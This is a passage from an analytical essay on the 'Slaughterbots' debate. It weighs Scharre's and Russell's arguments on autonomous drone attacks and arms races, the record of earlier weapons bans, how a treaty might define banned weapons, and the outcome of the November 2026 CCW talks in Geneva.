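The last part of the prediction has held. Nearly nine years later, no non-state group is known to have killed people on that scale with drones. Swarming was predicted only "eventually", so it is too early to judge that part, and even armies have barely begun to use swarms. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armies might integrate small swarms for tactical purposes in 15 to 20 years. A group with a dozen drones has less need for greater autonomy than an army does.

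Kallenborn's 2020 search found no massed attack besides the one in Syria, but it is too old to show whether attacks by non-state groups have become more frequent and larger by 2026, so that part of the forecast cannot be scored. Ukraine's attack on the air bases used nine times as many drones as the one in Syria, but it does not count because a state launched it.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence for Scharre's view that terrorists cannot operate on such a scale, because it fits Russell's view equally well. Russell expected the danger to come from mass-produced anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and no government is known to have mass-produced the ones in the film.

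In 2020 the commenter took the lack of any public development as a sign that such drones were "not so easy or useful". The post's writer replied that the film was meant as a warning, and that nobody would dismiss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, because the war had not happened. The writer also cited Turkey's Kargu as proof that companies were building lethal autonomous weapons. The Kargu does answer the claim that such weapons are too difficult to build, but it is very different from a swarm of palm-sized killer drones. The commenter has the better case on usefulness, at least for battlefields. Russia and Ukraine have had strong reason to build whatever kills soldiers most cheaply, and they have mainly chosen larger drones flown by human pilots. An attacker who wanted to kill unprotected civilians might choose differently.

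Scharre and the post's writer ended up with similar views on terrorists. The writer agreed that for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, small states that make or buy the weapons are a "far greater risk" than a rogue terrorist organisation. The writer thereby conceded much of what Scharre argued under his third and fourth assumptions. But the point also limits Scharre's argument, because a small state could order the drones openly instead of stealing them, and has soldiers to launch them.

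## Would a treaty ban work, and would it cover these weapons?

FLI paid for *Slaughterbots* to win support for a treaty. Scharre thought a treaty "won't solve the real problems humanity faces as autonomy advances in weapons". He argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from improvising crude robotic weapons, and that it might not even cover the drones in the film, which he called "fairly discriminate" because they kill the people they are sent to kill.

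### Terrorists and arms races

The first objection is correct in that nobody expects a terrorist group to obey a treaty. An article in The Cipher Brief added that a ban could backfire if it stopped law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves. That would be a serious problem, because large drone attacks may force defenders to automate. But whether a ban would stop them depends on the treaty's terms, and Russell does not want to ban systems that shoot down missiles.

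The objection also applies only to small attacks with converted hobby drones. A treaty binds the governments that license factories and place large orders, so a ban could prevent the attack that Russell and his co-authors feared even if it stopped no home-made weapons.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark answered that Scharre's pessimism was "inconsistent with the historical record", and that an unregulated arms race would not make anyone safer. "Unregulated" is an exaggeration. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre pointed out that governments already agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but they mostly limit how an army uses its weapons, and would not stop it from stockpiling a million drones that could lawfully be used against soldiers.

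Scharre also disputes the term "arms race". He told 80,000 Hours that scholars use it for rivals who push each other into abnormally high military spending, and that Bloomberg had estimated AI spending at about 1% of the US defence budget. This is a fair point about the term, but rivals copying one another's weapons can be dangerous even if they spend little.

Aguirre made the case against an arms race more fully in 2020, in the forum post that drew the sceptical commenter's objections. He granted that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives, but thought they would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose they save N soldiers in a conventional war and raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill M people. They then cost lives on balance if

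rise in probability × M > N

If N is 50,000 and M is 1 billion, the low end of Aguirre's range, a rise of just 0.005 percentage points is enough.

The commenter replied that the probability might fall, because losing only machines in a clash gives leaders less reason to escalate. Nobody has measured this effect, so the formula mainly shows how much depends on it. Aguirre was worried here about autonomous weapons fighting each other too fast for people to intervene. A ban on small drones that hunt people would do little about that, so his argument supports a much broader treaty than the film does.

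### What earlier bans achieved

Russell bases his hopes for a treaty largely on the ban on biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. President Nixon became convinced that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell argues that both governments have already accepted the argument he makes about drones, which is that powerful countries lose when mass killing becomes cheap.

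The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter. Its members must declare certain industrial chemicals and admit inspectors, and they have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin in 2017. Controls on industry also did not stop Islamic State from making mustard gas, though it made far less than governments once held. One might hope for roughly the same from controls on drones, which would limit large arsenals better than small ones.

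The 1997 landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Scharre explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast that armies could use mines lawfully if they marked and recorded their minefields, but many scattered them from the air instead. Campaigners concluded that armies would not use mines responsibly and should not have them. Some people make the same argument about autonomous weapons, and Scharre called it "pretty reasonable and defensible". However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving because they felt less safe than when they gave up mines.

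In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth also find a mixed record. They write that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far, but that attempts to limit unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of cities did not last.

Russell and his co-authors are therefore right that bans can work. Scharre (2024) later made much the same point in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, writing that governments had had "relative success" in banning chemical and biological weapons and cluster munitions. But the record does not show that a ban on autonomous weapons would succeed like the ban on blinding lasers rather than fail like the limits on submarines.

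Whether a treaty ban would work depends partly on how useful armies find the weapon. Armies can manage without blinding lasers, but countries fighting a world war thought submarines and bombers could decide it. Scharre thinks the military value of autonomous weapons as a whole is "simply too great" for a total ban, but that the harm from those that target people far exceeds their value. His second claim seems plausible for the film's microdrones, which no army is known to have mass-produced. It seems less plausible for the larger drones that hunt soldiers in Ukraine, where jamming gives both armies a reason to want autonomy.

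A second difficulty is that the autonomy is in the software. Scharre and Lamberth say that AI, unlike landmines and missiles, has countless civilian uses, and they think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible. A ban on one type of weapon avoids that problem but is still hard to verify. Inspectors can test a chemical plant for nerve agent, but they may find the same motors, cameras and explosives in a crate of armed quadcopters whether or not the drones need pilots. A government could keep a million piloted drones, obey the treaty for years, and install the banned software on the first day of a war.

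A treaty could still stop companies from openly advertising and exporting drones that pick out and kill people. That would make such weapons scarcer in peacetime, when a small state or an armed group might otherwise buy them. The treaty would protect much less against a country that already had the drones and decided to cheat.

### Which ban would cover the film's drones?

Scharre's second objection is about how a treaty defines what it bans. The laws of war prohibit weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, and much of the early campaign against autonomous weapons relied on that principle. Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch first wrote to him in 2013 about robots that might mistake children with toy guns for soldiers. He now considers the emphasis on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. Better software would make such accidents rarer, but it would also make the weapon in the film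 more effective.

A treaty that banned only indiscriminate weapons would probably leave that weapon legal, as Scharre feared. Other definitions would not.

| What the treaty bans | Would it cover the film's drones? |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate autonomous weapons | Probably not, if the face recognition works |
| All autonomous weapons | Yes, along with many that attack ships, radars or missiles |
| Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Probably, but "meaningful" leaves room for argument |
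| Autonomous weapons that target people | Yes |
| Anti-personnel autonomous weapons below a set weight and payload | Yes, but not larger drones that do the same job |

The third definition comes from the 2015 open letter that Russell helped write. It may not cover the drones in the film, because somebody chose the victims. If an attacker gives a drone one person's photograph and launches it, a lawyer could argue that a human decided who would die. That argument is much weaker if the drone kills whoever fits a profile. Scharre's 2024 proposal for a minimum standard of human involvement would help, because it would require a person to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack was lawful before authorizing it.

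The last definition in the table came from a meeting at Tegmark's house in late 2019, where supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons looked for a compromise. They discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell found a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. States still roughly observe that ban.

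He thought a size limit would be better than nothing, but expected manufacturers to keep pushing for smaller weapons and a black market to appear. The limit would also miss many existing weapons. If a new treaty set the minimum payload at 400 grams, the Kargu-2, which carries nearly 1,400 grams of explosive, would be legal.

Scharre had warned on the Future of Life Institute podcast that bans tied to particular technology often become outdated. Early agreements on poison gas prohibited firing it in artillery shells, so in the First World War the Germans opened canisters and let the wind carry it. He thought it better to start by asking which decisions people should make in war, no matter what machines become able to do.

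A ban on autonomous weapons that target people avoids most of these problems. It covers the film's drones, however accurate they are, and larger drones, but not missile defences. Many advocates had come to support this approach by 2021. That year, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people, and regulate the rest. FLI also called for a ban on weapons that target people in its sequel to the film. Aguirre had written in 2020 that weapons like slaughterbots should be "first in line" for prohibition because they were easy to abuse and of little military use to major powers.

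### Scharre's change of position

In 2020 Scharre told the Future of Life Institute that he saw value in agreeing on some rules, even if "the specific rules don't really matter that much". He thought the process would get officials, scientists and campaigners used to working together before more dangerous kinds of AI arrived. He still did not share Russell's fears, and he was not arguing that the laws of war needed new limits.

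Aguirre made this argument at greater length the same year. He thought governing advanced AI would require rival military powers to cooperate, and that the necessary methods and institutions were unlikely to develop quickly or without groundwork. He saw autonomous weapons as a chance for governments to practise on something that most AI researchers already opposed. The commenter wondered whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about coordinating on AI. Aguirre considered the Biological Weapons Convention a better comparison. On this argument, governments have a reason to want a treaty even if it does little about drones, but a failed negotiation would set a bad precedent.

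By February 2024 Scharre favoured a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though he still thought attempts to ban autonomous weapons entirely were "likely futile". The narrower ban was one of his five proposals in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, and he said governments could adopt it before the use of such weapons became widespread. His main reason was that software would struggle to tell a combatant from a farmer with a rifle, or to recognise a soldier trying to surrender. He also warned that a state that cared little about civilians could use hordes of autonomous weapons to "target and kill thousands at a time".

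That is close to what Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark had warned of in 2018, although Scharre put the weapons in the hands of a government, not terrorists. He also wrote that the window to regulate them was "closing fast", nearly the same words Russell uses to end the film. The ban he proposed would cover the film's drones, so it resolves his own second objection but not his first. He never suggested that the ban would keep a terrorist from building a crude weapon.

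In late 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that countries should agree on some "rules of the road" for autonomous weapons, but that he was more frightened of AI-designed biological weapons.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The need for consensus gives every member a veto, which Scharre called "a recipe for dysfunction". When Russell wrote in 2022, 30 countries had declared support for a treaty, but the United States and Russia were preventing talks on anything legally binding. The Americans had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

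Support for a treaty had grown a great deal when the CCW's members met for their review conference on 16 November 2026. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries had voted for a related UN resolution in October. He also described a draft mandate from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028. By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

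The talks did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates had to talk informally to get round the veto. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

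Negotiators announced at 4:30 on the Saturday morning that countries will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and that a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted firmer rules but compromised in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. One diplomat complained that military powers had imposed many obstacles, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

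Both of Scharre's objections concern what a ban would do once it existed, so the conference did not test them. It does show how hard it is to reach a ban when a large majority wants binding rules but some of the main military powers do not. It also gives some indication of how well a ban might hold, because governments that resist binding rules on a weapon probably expect to need that weapon.

The majority could negotiate elsewhere. Russell expected the matter to move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, or outside the UN, as the landmine campaign did. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after a body that required consensus had failed to agree on it, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

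Scharre says a ban is meaningless without the major military powers. The landmine treaty suggests this is too strong, because its members destroyed tens of millions of mines even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. But a drone treaty without the countries that resisted binding rules in Geneva would not bind Israel, which makes the Harpy, or Turkey, which makes the Kargu. These are Russell's two main examples of autonomous weapons already on sale.
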